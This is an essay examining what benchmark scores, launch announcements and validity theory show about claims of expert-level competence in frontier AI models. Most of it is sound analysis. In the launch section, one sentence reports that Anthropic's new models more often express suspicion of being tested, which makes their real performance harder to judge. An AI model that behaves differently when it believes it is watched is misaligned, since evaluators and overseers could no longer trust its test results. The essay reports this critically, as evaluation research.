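# What benchmark scores show about expert competence in frontier AI models

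## Benchmarks, experts and open-ended work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. Benchmark scores have also become the usual evidence for the claim that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) now perform at the level of human experts. Most of these systems are large language models, which take in text, and often images or files, and produce text. Many people take the claim to mean that a model scoring like a lawyer on a law test could presumably do a lawyer's work. Whether that follows depends on how the model got its score and how closely a lawyer's work resembles a test.

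### How a benchmark produces a score

Someone first writes the tasks, or items. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice question, where a program compares the model's answer with a key. For a coding task, the program may run the model's code and check that it behaves correctly. A memo or an essay has no single right wording, so graders work from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets. The graders can be human specialists, but often the grader is a second language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises checking such automatic marks against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

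A model's benchmark score depends on how many attempts it gets and how evaluators combine the results. Language models produce their output partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next, and evaluators therefore run several trials. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving an item on each independent try. Its average score on that item is 60%. Under a rule called pass@k, the model passes if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − 0.6)^k, or about 99% for five attempts. If all five answers must be correct, the chance is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Which figure is relevant depends on the use. Five attempts at a piece of code may be fine if a quick test picks out the one that works. A client who receives five legal memos, only one of them sound, is worse off because they may not be able to tell which one it is.

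A model on its own only returns text, so engineers put it inside a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns, to let it search the web, open files or run code. A model that acts through these tools, sees the result and acts again is called an agent. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and a poor harness leads to under-elicitation, a test result below what the model can actually do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, suspected under-elicitation in the first runs of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects that had taken people 29 hours on average. The models had one hour per project and a computer without much of the relevant software. The benchmark's makers later extended the time and installed more programs, and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored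 only 4%. But one of the test setups was a Linux desktop that could not run Photoshop, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the model.

Contamination and saturation also affect how a score should be interpreted. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers, which can raise its score without improving its ability. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, call it "basically inevitable" because training datasets are now too large for anyone to clean thoroughly. Saturation occurs when the top scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong models.

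To compare a model with experts, evaluators also need a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, the test conditions, and any important differences between the people's test and the model's. These details matter because specialists who have half an hour, no internet and questions from outside their own subfield set a much lower bar than the same specialists with a library and a week. Evaluators have not yet settled on common practices even for the basics, and the US standards agency NIST said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

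### Three meanings of "expert-level"

Someone who calls a model expert-level may be making any of three claims. The test-item claim is that the model matches experts on a particular set of questions. The work-product claim is that it can produce single pieces of work, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a design, of professional quality. The role claim is much broader. It is that the model can carry an expert's responsibilities, which means taking on work as it comes in, working out what the work requires, and doing so reliably across the situations that the profession meets.

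Evidence that a model does well on a test is at best indirect evidence that it can do professional work. A good lawyer might do badly in a law exam thirty years after law school, and some people who excel in exams are hopeless with clients. An exam result is still informative about a human candidate because examiners know roughly what else people who pass can usually do. Nobody can assume the same of a language model, so construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure) becomes a pressing concern. The International Network leaves whether a system can perform specialised tasks at a professional level out of its guide to automated testing, and notes that assessing this requires expertise in the field concerned.

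The difference between the work-product claim and the role claim is easier to overlook, because professionals are paid for their work products. Brand and Burnham looked at three benchmarks built from economically valuable digital work and concluded that high scores on them would not imply the automation of whole professions. In each benchmark, the system receives one fixed prompt, works alone, and submits one set of outputs. Professionals usually go back and forth with a client or manager to find out what is wanted, and they have to consider their employer's policies and strategy. Brand and Burnham still expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. They foresee people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, which would greatly change working life without replacing the worker.

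### What makes a task open-ended

The work these benchmarks leave out is largely open-ended. A task is open-ended to the extent that its goal is partly unsettled at the start, the worker has to find the relevant information, and no answer key exists, so the worker must judge when the result is good enough. Evaluators sometimes use the term more loosely, for any test item with many acceptable answers. An essay question that supplies all the facts fits this looser sense but has little of the first two features.

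Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, examined the same difference in the early decades of AI research. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can also represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
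4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into such a representation.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation captures accurately how the world will respond.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these features. Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives a budget and either the size of the family or the number of rooms. Further conversation adds detail but leaves much of the goal open. At the outset, there is no test to tell a good design from a bad one, and nobody could list all the forms and materials that might be considered.

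Architects design a house by breaking the problem into smaller ones. They divide the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. Designing the heating system is then close to a textbook exercise, with an indoor temperature to maintain, a minimum expected outdoor temperature, and a figure for heat loss through the walls. The design is well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large", and much of the risk lies in how the parts fit together. A later decision can undo an earlier one, and a requirement the architect doesn't think of is never tested.

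Simon suggested that the world contains no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has "formalized for problem solvers". A benchmark item fits that description, because its writer has already chosen the question, collected the facts and fixed the test of success. The score measures the work that remains. Automated scoring also encourages the use of such items since, as the International Network warns, it can favour whatever machines can score easily. Being easy for a machine to score is nearly the same as Simon's first mark of a well-structured problem.

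A high score on formalized benchmark items is some evidence of expert competence, because solving a problem still takes thought after someone has formalized it. Simon accepted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving a problem its structure, but he rejected the stronger view that all the real thinking happens there. He and his colleague Allen Newell argued that if it did, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anybody, which is plainly untrue.

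Simon thought ill-structured problems were within reach of machines. He regarded the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems as vague and fluid, pointed out that even chess is ill structured over a whole game, and saw no reason why computers would need an unknown kind of process to handle ill-structured problems. He thought the programs of 1973 mostly lacked a very large memory of potentially relevant knowledge, and today's language models arguably have something like it. His account therefore gives no reason to expect them to fail at open-ended work, but it does explain why success on well-structured items can't establish that they are able to do it.

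### Routine and adaptive expertise

In psychology, *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) draws a related distinction between routine and adaptive human experts. Routine experts are fast, accurate and so practised that they work automatically, but they are inflexible when they face a new kind of problem. Adaptive experts are also efficient, and they understand why their procedures work, so they can judge whether a variation would do as well and change the procedure when conditions change.

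Hatano and Inagaki's example of a routine expert is an amateur gardener who has grown the same flowers many times in a greenhouse that automatically controls temperature and humidity. The gardener can succeed by following instructions, without knowing what conditions suit the flowers or what is in the fertiliser. A traditional farmer works without these controls, and plants and seasons vary, so the farmer keeps adjusting, sees what each adjustment does, and gradually learns how the crop works. The farmer can then probably deal with an unfamiliar disease or an unusual summer.

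Variation of this kind is one of three influences that Hatano and Inagaki thought might encourage adaptive expertise. They also proposed that people experiment more when the result matters little, and when those around them value understanding above quick performance. They called these ideas tentative and the evidence thin, so the distinction is more useful as vocabulary than as established theory. Hatano's studies of abacus users offer some firmer evidence of how narrow a trained skill can be. The most accomplished users, who could calculate on an imagined abacus, could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but they remembered only the usual seven or so letters or names of fruit. Testing only digits would have made their memory seem exceptional in general.

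The same caution applies to benchmarks. Routine and adaptive experts may score alike on items that resemble past practice, and the difference between them appears only when conditions change. A high score on a single, stable format therefore does not show whether a model's expertise is routine or adaptive.

### The same lawyer, three tasks

An invented example shows how each claim differs from the last. A lawyer who specialises in commercial contracts encounters her subject in three forms.

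A lawyer sitting an exam reads that a seller offers a warehouse for £900,000. The buyer offers £850,000, the seller refuses, and the buyer then writes to accept the original price. The lawyer must decide whether there is a contract. The exam paper gives every relevant fact and four possible answers, and the examiner has the answer key. To choose "no", the lawyer has to recall that a counter-offer ends the original offer and see that the rule applies. If a model answers such questions correctly as often as qualified lawyers do, over a large enough set, the result supports the test-item claim.

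At work, a partner in her firm hands her a sixty-page supply contract and asks for a memo on whether their client may end it early, and at what cost. She has been given the document, the question, the reader and the form of the answer, but she must still find the clauses that matter, read them together, notice that an amendment at the back has changed the notice period, and decide how firmly to state an uncertain conclusion. There is no answer key, though another contract lawyer could write a decent rubric or compare her memo with a colleague's. If graders rate a model's memos as highly as those of lawyers, that supports the work-product claim.

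Suppose a client calls her lawyer just before selling her family firm to a larger competitor. The papers are ready to sign, but she says only that the deal "feels wrong". The price might be too low. Part of it might depend on future profits that the buyer will control, or a non-compete clause might keep her son out of the trade. She might simply be sad to sell. The lawyer has to find out whether there is a legal problem at all by choosing what to ask, which documents to request and whom to call, and each answer may change what the problem is. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) reports that experts' knowledge affects what they notice and how they represent and interpret it. The lawyer relies on such knowledge when she sees that an ordinary clause is missing from the file. She may need to raise something the client never asked about. She also has to decide when she has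 looked far enough, and then advise the client to sign, renegotiate or walk away. Even years later, nobody may know whether different advice would have been better.

Suppose the trouble turns out to be the profit-linked payment. The lawyer could then write an exam question that quotes the clause, sets out the facts and offers four answers. A good student or a current model might well get it right, but the lawyer would already have done most of the job by finding the problem. A correct answer is no evidence that the student or the model could have found it. One good call with one client would not establish the role claim either, because that claim concerns a whole practice and all its clients.

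The three claims therefore need different evidence. Scores on fixed-answer questions bear on the test-item claim, and graded comparisons of finished work bear on the work-product claim. For the role claim, researchers can use simulated workplaces with scattered information, trials and case reports from real practice, and open-world evaluations. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses that last term for long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers study closely in small numbers.

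## How developers and commentators claim expert-level performance

Developers rarely say whether they are making a test-item, work-product or role claim. A typical launch announcement has a phrase such as "expert level", benchmark scores and a few customer quotes, so readers have to work out what the developer compared with what. Five launches between March 2023 and November 2026 show how the claims have changed.

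### Five launch claims

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed "a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The bar exam is the licensing test for American lawyers, so the comparison group was largely law graduates who had yet to practise. A later re-analysis disputed the percentile, but even if it is correct, the result supports only a claim about performance on test questions. OpenAI claimed little more than that, and in the same announcement called GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

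Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much stronger claim about GPT-5 in August 2025, which has been quoted in two versions. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025) quotes him as saying that using GPT-5 felt like "talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *GPT-5* transcribes the launch livestream as "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Altman may have said both on different occasions. In the livestream he also compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4o to a college student. Neither quotation cites a test or an actual group of PhD holders as evidence, only how a conversation feels. But Altman also promised that this expert could help with "whatever your goals are", and anyone relying on that promise would need GPT-5 to be able to fill an expert's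 role in every field.

OpenAI's next claim was narrower and better supported. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025), OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The evidence was GDPval, a benchmark of work products such as spreadsheets and presentations from 44 occupations. Expert judges rated the model's work as good as or better than that of industry professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and strictly better in 49.8%. OpenAI qualified this claim about work products. It described the tasks as "well-specified", suggested that the model could help with professional work "when paired with human oversight", and told readers to double-check anything critical.

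In the same announcement, OpenAI also used "expert-level" to describe test problems. It called FrontierMath a test of "expert-level mathematics", and GPT-5.2 Thinking failed most of the problems, solving 40.3% of those in the first three tiers and 14.6% of those in the hardest tier.

Press coverage can easily obscure such limits. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* used the subheading "First model to reach expert-level performance on knowledge work" and included the words "well-specified tasks" only in the text below. The article also described the rise in the GDPval score as a month's progress, although the earlier score was for GPT-5, which was then four months old.

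OpenAI made a broader claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited the model with "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". It cited near-perfect scores on three benchmarks: the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also quoted customers. Niko Grupen of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, wrote that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does".

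The comparison group had also changed. OpenAI's score tables compare Astra with other AI models, not with professionals, and they omit GDPval. Astra scored 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. Those scores beat the other models listed, but without a human baseline nobody can tell whether 40.9% is a good score. The clearest comparison with people came from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3. He wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the benchmark consists of puzzle games and doesn't test professional work.

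OpenAI made one claim directly relevant to open-ended work. It wrote that when instructions leave room for interpretation, Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks "focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". A lawyer with a worried client needs the same skill, so this is part of the role claim. OpenAI supported its claim about Astra with a few worked examples and compared the model only with earlier ones.

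Many of OpenAI's qualifications are in the footnotes. It ran ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness, which changes two settings. The scores it reports are the highest achieved at any level of computing effort, and the research versions it tested may behave slightly differently from ChatGPT. In the main text, OpenAI acknowledged concerns that contamination, through exposure to old software flaws, might have affected the cybersecurity results. It therefore built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. Someone who saw only the perfect score would have a very different picture of the model. However, the gap doesn't measure contamination, because the newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit.

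On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with stronger safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described them as "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges". The headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* also quoted a description of them as built for "open-ended technical work". A staff engineer ranks above a senior engineer at many software firms, and much of the job is deciding what is worth building. The comparison is therefore accurate only if the models can do the whole job, including making those decisions.

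Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes several of the finished projects that open Anthropic's launch text. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. A similar team took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. These projects resemble open-ended work much more than an exam does. But Anthropic picked them, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the model fails. The stated comparison was with another AI model, so it doesn't show how the work compares with a staff engineer's.

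Anthropic qualified its claims too. As Mediasat reported, Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more software vulnerabilities than its predecessor on one internal test, but Anthropic said in a footnote that the model was roughly level with the cheaper Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, the company also warned that the new models more often express suspicion of being tested than any of its other recent models, and that this makes their performance in real conditions harder to judge.

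### Which scores developers choose to show

Developers choose which benchmarks appear in a launch announcement. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined those choices for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, seven American or European and four Chinese. They recorded every benchmark in each main announcement and classified it by what its makers said it measured. They left out technical papers and model cards (documents detailing a model's testing and safety) because they wanted to study what developers advertise to the public.

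The announcements studied used 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, featured in 46.8% of the announcements, while the fifteenth most popular featured in 16.0%. Developers also disagreed about what a benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench is described by its creators as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once labelled it "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, developers tested their models on benchmarks they had fully or partly created.

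Published criticism seems to have had little effect on these choices. Humanity's Last Exam is a popular benchmark of very hard academic questions. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark in the announcements came after that report.

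Two popular benchmarks, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, were designed to track progress towards "Expert AGI" by testing a broad range of academic subjects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-like abilities. Expert AGI would match at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Baack and colleagues object that this definition does not specify who the skilled adults are or how many tasks would be enough. They also found that tests of supposedly general knowledge lean heavily towards science. GPQA Diamond contains only chemistry, physics and biology, and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics.

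Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements have become "flexible narrative devices", which developers use more for market positioning than for scientific comparison. Their figures show that announcements are a poor basis for comparing models, but their evidence about motive is weaker. They studied documents and didn't interview the developers, and they counted generators of images, audio and video as models, which need different tests. Benchmarks also saturate, which gives developers a good reason to move to new ones.

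A missing score is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models have no published result on GPQA Diamond, and that the public record can't show whether their developers skipped the test or kept the result private. The same uncertainty applies to GDPval, which is missing from Astra's tables.

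Many people who work with AI models treat published scores with caution. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One software developer said he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. Another engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for comparing the health of two people. A researcher in medical AI had found that multiple-choice results were a poor guide to how models performed in clinical settings.

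The interviewees were few and mostly men, some were recruited through personal contacts, and they spoke in 2024, before the current generation of benchmarks. Still, they trusted benchmarks to show that one model was better than another, while those in product and policy work wanted other evidence before deciding that a model was good enough for a job. This distinction matters for all five launches because an expert-level claim is a claim that a model is good enough, and a table in which Astra beats its rivals is evidence only that it is better than they are.

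### The dispute over "PhD-level"

Altman's phrase has no agreed meaning. Fortnow suggested that PhD-level intelligence is the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes test this with an oral exam on papers students receive in advance. Fortnow questioned GPT-5 about two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes through a network. One showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not. GPT-5's answers were a little more technical than he wanted, but he thought it would probably have passed such an exam.

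Fortnow in effect accepted the claim about an exam, but he didn't take it to mean that GPT-5 could do a PhD student's job. A doctorate requires significant original research, and he had not been able to get any language model to make real progress on an open question. He thought the models might have PhD-level expertise but could not replace the students who do the research.

Readers questioned his choice of test. One replied that oral exams work for people because people can't remember very much without understanding it. That may not be true of a language model, so the test may lack construct validity. Another proposed a harder test, in which the system would take a research paper, ask the clarifying questions a bright student would ask, and then write a paper proving a more general theorem. A third thought GPT-5 was as insightful as a good PhD student in any 30-minute conversation but couldn't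 stay with one problem for months.

Other readers doubted that language models understand anything. One pointed out that the models make more mistakes when multiplying longer numbers, and took this as proof that they have no concept of multiplication. Someone else replied that most PhD students would also fail to multiply large numbers in their heads, and that nobody minds if the students use a calculator.

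Part of Fortnow's case is now out of date. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. OpenAI wrote that Astra "helped establish" the result, a phrase that doesn't specify how much of the work people did or who chose the problem. The result is still the kind of progress on an open question that Fortnow had looked for a year earlier and not found.

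Marcus rejected Altman's claim. He reported that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of chess and made errors in images that anybody working in a bike shop could have avoided. He also cited a petition in which 3,000 users asked OpenAI to bring back an older model. The petition is weak evidence, since people can prefer a model for reasons unrelated to expertise. The errors are good evidence against the claim that GPT-5 is an expert "in anything", because an expert in chess would know the rules. They show little about whether GPT-5 could read a research paper, and Marcus granted that it was "not a terrible model".

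He also concluded more broadly that language models fail when they have to generalise beyond their training data, and that making them larger would not fix this. Part of his evidence was that GPT-5 did worse than a rival on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Thirteen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for Astra. GPT-5's low score therefore no longer supports his argument, though Astra's result doesn't show whether models generalise well outside such puzzles.

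### Users who found an engineer

Some users believe that the newest models already do an expert's job. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". Its writers had used more than 20 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models process) on practical projects. These included a dozen internal or personal tools, an AI player for a complicated board game, and an incomplete but working replacement for two commercial services that programmers use. One main Astra agent often managed 20 to 50 others.

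This is a role claim based on sustained use on real work. But the writers' human comparison was more modest than the headline phrase. They compared Astra with a junior engineer who might cost $200 to $1,000 a day, against about $100 for two days of the model's work. They chose the projects and judged the results themselves, without a side-by-side comparison with an engineer's work. They disclosed that they wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits. One reader replied that the fair comparison would be the cost of reliable finished work, including the time people spend checking it.

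The same article reported that "Greg says AGI is here", presumably meaning Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI did not describe Astra as AGI in its launch announcement. Latent Space relayed the claim without defining AGI, so it's unclear what evidence would count for or against it.

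## What must hold for a score to show a competence

Nobody can observe "PhD-level intelligence" directly, so anyone who claims a model has it must infer it. Psychologists have long made the same kind of inference about people, because they can't see intelligence or anxiety, only how somebody behaves or answers questions. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what the makers of a psychological test should investigate before publishing it. Its main new idea was construct validity, which two of its members soon explained at greater length.

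### Measuring something nobody can see

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that a test needs construct validity when no outcome and no set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested. Cronbach and Meehl called such a quality a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Some tests don't need construct validity. An employer might test how well applicants handle blocks, even though the job involves no blocks, because the scores may predict who will work well. The employer can check this against the workers' later performance. A firm hiring typists can ask them to type, and then mainly needs to know whether the test passages resemble its usual work. Scientific expertise, however, is a construct, because no exam, list of publications or single discovery defines it.

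They imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating. But a tester who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, students with high scores also strike their friends as tense, and patients diagnosed with an anxiety state score higher than other groups. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

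None of these results would settle the matter alone, but together they support the anxiety interpretation, because a theory of anxiety predicts which measures should rise together and which should not. Cronbach and Meehl called the connected laws that make up such a theory a nomological network. They also noted that people who mean different things by a word can't accept the same evidence. If one person uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, a result that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. The word "expert" has the same problem, because some people use it for someone who knows a great deal about a field and others for someone who can do original research in it.

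Messick argued in *Validity* (1987, also published as a handbook chapter in 1989) that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it calls for several lines of evidence. He also argued that testers must justify both how they interpret a score and how they use it, and must consider the consequences of testing as well as the evidence. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself, so the same scores can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

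### From answers to a decision

Messick's framework was so broad that testers found it hard to apply. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out a more practical procedure. Testers first write out their claim as an argument, including every inference and assumption between the answers and the conclusion. They then check whether the argument is complete and whether each part of it is plausible. The argument usually has four steps, from the answers to a score, then to performance on similar items, then to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision.

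Suppose a model correctly answers 190 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on a graduate science test, and someone claims that its 95% score shows it is an expert scientist.

The step from answers to score depends on the answer key, on the program that reads the model's answers, and on whether the developer counted the first attempt or the best of several. Errors in the key matter most near the top of the scale. If the key is wrong on 10 of the 200 questions, a scientist who answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers, which may be a sign that it saw them in training. Evidence for this step would include specialists' independent answers to the questions, a manual check of the answer-reading program, and a stated number of attempts. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on assessment through simulation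 and other methods, also lists trials of the wording and response options and, for tests that people mark, the selection and training of the markers.

The next step is to infer from the score on these 200 questions how well the model would do on all questions of the same kind. If the 200 were a random draw from a large pool, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. But question writers rarely draw at random, and instead write about what they know or reuse questions that are easy to get. A model can also average 95% and still be weak in one subject, for example if it scores 99% in physics, 99% in biology and 87% in chemistry, with the same number of questions in each. This step therefore needs a plan showing which topics the test covers and in what proportions, a score for each topic, and the model's results on reworded questions and on new ones that no developer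 has seen.

The inference from answering similar questions to doing real science is much harder to support. Scientists choose problems, design experiments, notice when an instrument is malfunctioning, and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. A multiple-choice test leaves out most of this. Adding a human baseline doesn't test these skills either. If practising scientists average 70% on the same questions and a model scores higher, the comparison shows only that the model is better at answering those questions, which isn't the work scientists do.

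Researchers could support this step by giving several models the test and real research tasks, and having scientists judge the research without knowing which model produced it. If the models with higher test scores also did better research, the score would be some guide to research ability. The study would need models with a wide range of scores, because if they all scored between 93% and 97%, such small differences could hardly explain why one did better research than another.

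Even if the evidence is good and the model really is capable of scientific work, a laboratory deciding what to let it do would still need to know how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone would catch it in time, and how the alternatives compare. A model can often be wrong and still be useful if it proposes ten experiments for a chemist to choose from, but not if it orders chemicals and starts reactions unsupervised.

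Theorists disagree about whether this last step belongs to validity. Messick included the use of scores and its consequences in validity. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether a use of it is justified are "incompatible concerns", and that one word shouldn't cover both. The laboratory needs to answer both questions, whether or not both count as validity.

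The argument is only as strong as its weakest step. Adding another thousand multiple-choice questions would narrow the margin of error, but it would not strengthen the step from answering questions to doing research. A weak step doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The model may be an excellent scientist, but the 95% score would not establish that.

### Two claims from one Olympiad result

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI evaluation. They imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and compare two claims someone might base on this result. The first is that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions. The second is that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

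The first claim is about what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, something that testers can measure directly. They think the Olympiad result supports this claim reasonably well because, in their view, Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That premise is doubtful, since competitors can in principle solve the problems with school mathematics. But testers can check the claim without relying on that premise, by giving the system exercises from a linear algebra textbook and marking its answers.

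No textbook could settle the second claim in the same way, because mathematical reasoning is a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues note that human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and that Olympiad results provide little evidence about any of these. Someone defending the second claim would first have to say what expert mathematical reasoning consists of and show that the tests cover all of it. They would also have to show that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning, don't simply reflect something else, such as memory, and extend to problems outside competitions. In general, a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the tester measured.

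Much of that evidence is difficult to collect because nobody has the theory to organise it. Psychologists have proposed networks that connect human abilities, such as working memory, with particular tests, such as arithmetic. Salaudeen and colleagues call an explicit network of this kind for AI a "missing piece". Without one, success in one area is a poor basis for predicting success in another. Their example is a system that reasons well about physics but badly about psychology.

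They criticise the habit of dismissing a benchmark altogether because it fails to measure reasoning, and quote Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". An Olympiad score can still support a more modest claim. So can a score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They consider it better evidence that a system can answer such questions than that it can reason in general.

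How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what might go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would require strict conditions and independent replication for a claim about reasoning in medical triage, but would accept less evidence for one about reasoning in puzzle games.

### Tests made for people

A score on even a well-made exam may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. The learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle made this argument in Communications of the ACM when headlines announced that ChatGPT could pass school, university and law exams. Test makers typically try out each question on a sample of people and keep it only if people with more ability in the subject get it right more often than people with less. This shows that the question separates strong students from weak ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the question does the same for models, because the sample contained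 none.

Examiners also rely on a link between the skills an exam tests and the skills it leaves out. A chemistry student who can answer questions about reaction rates has usually also spent many afternoons in a laboratory working out the cause of puzzling results, because the same course teaches both. Examiners can therefore treat a good exam result as a sign of laboratory skills they didn't test. They can check the link by comparing exam results with other measures of the same people's performance.

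A language model learns to answer exam questions mainly from text and from further training on tasks, without having to spend time in a laboratory. It may have all, some or none of the skills that usually accompany a good exam result in people, and the exam score can't show which. To find out whether exam scores and these skills are also linked in models, researchers would have to test the same models on exam questions and on the work itself.

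Roschelle's point about how test makers choose their questions doesn't depend on how shallow ChatGPT was. Even if a model had deep knowledge, we would need separate evidence that its exam scores go with the other skills. Roschelle did think ChatGPT was shallow, and compared it to a housepainter who had taught himself physics from encyclopedias. The man was a fine conversationalist, but his knowledge was "a mile wide but only an inch deep", and unlike a physicist, he soon ran into trouble when he had to trace an explanation back to basic principles. Roschelle thought that language models had the same weakness because they learned from the order of words in sentences. He was judging an early version of ChatGPT, so his view is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. By August 2025, Lance Fortnow already thought that GPT-5 would probably pass an oral exam on research papers, which requires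 more than encyclopedia knowledge.

Cronbach and Meehl write that a test of intellectual ability remains a valid measure if coaching pupils for it improves their schoolwork as well as their scores, but is a poor one if only the scores improve. A developer that trains a model to do better on a science benchmark could likewise check whether the model also gets better at research tasks that were not part of the training.

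The argument about human tests removes one reason to believe that a high-scoring model is an expert, but it gives no reason to believe that the model isn't one. The argument also applies to low scores. An adult who can't count the letters in a short word would probably struggle with a legal contract too, because both failures might come from poor literacy. A model's mistakes may not go together in this way, so a silly error is weaker evidence of general incompetence in a model than in a person.

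### When it doesn't matter who did the task

One objection to these requirements is that a correctly completed task counts no matter who completed it. If a model finds and repairs the fault in a program, the program works, and its owner doesn't need a theory of programming ability or assurance that the model thinks like an engineer.

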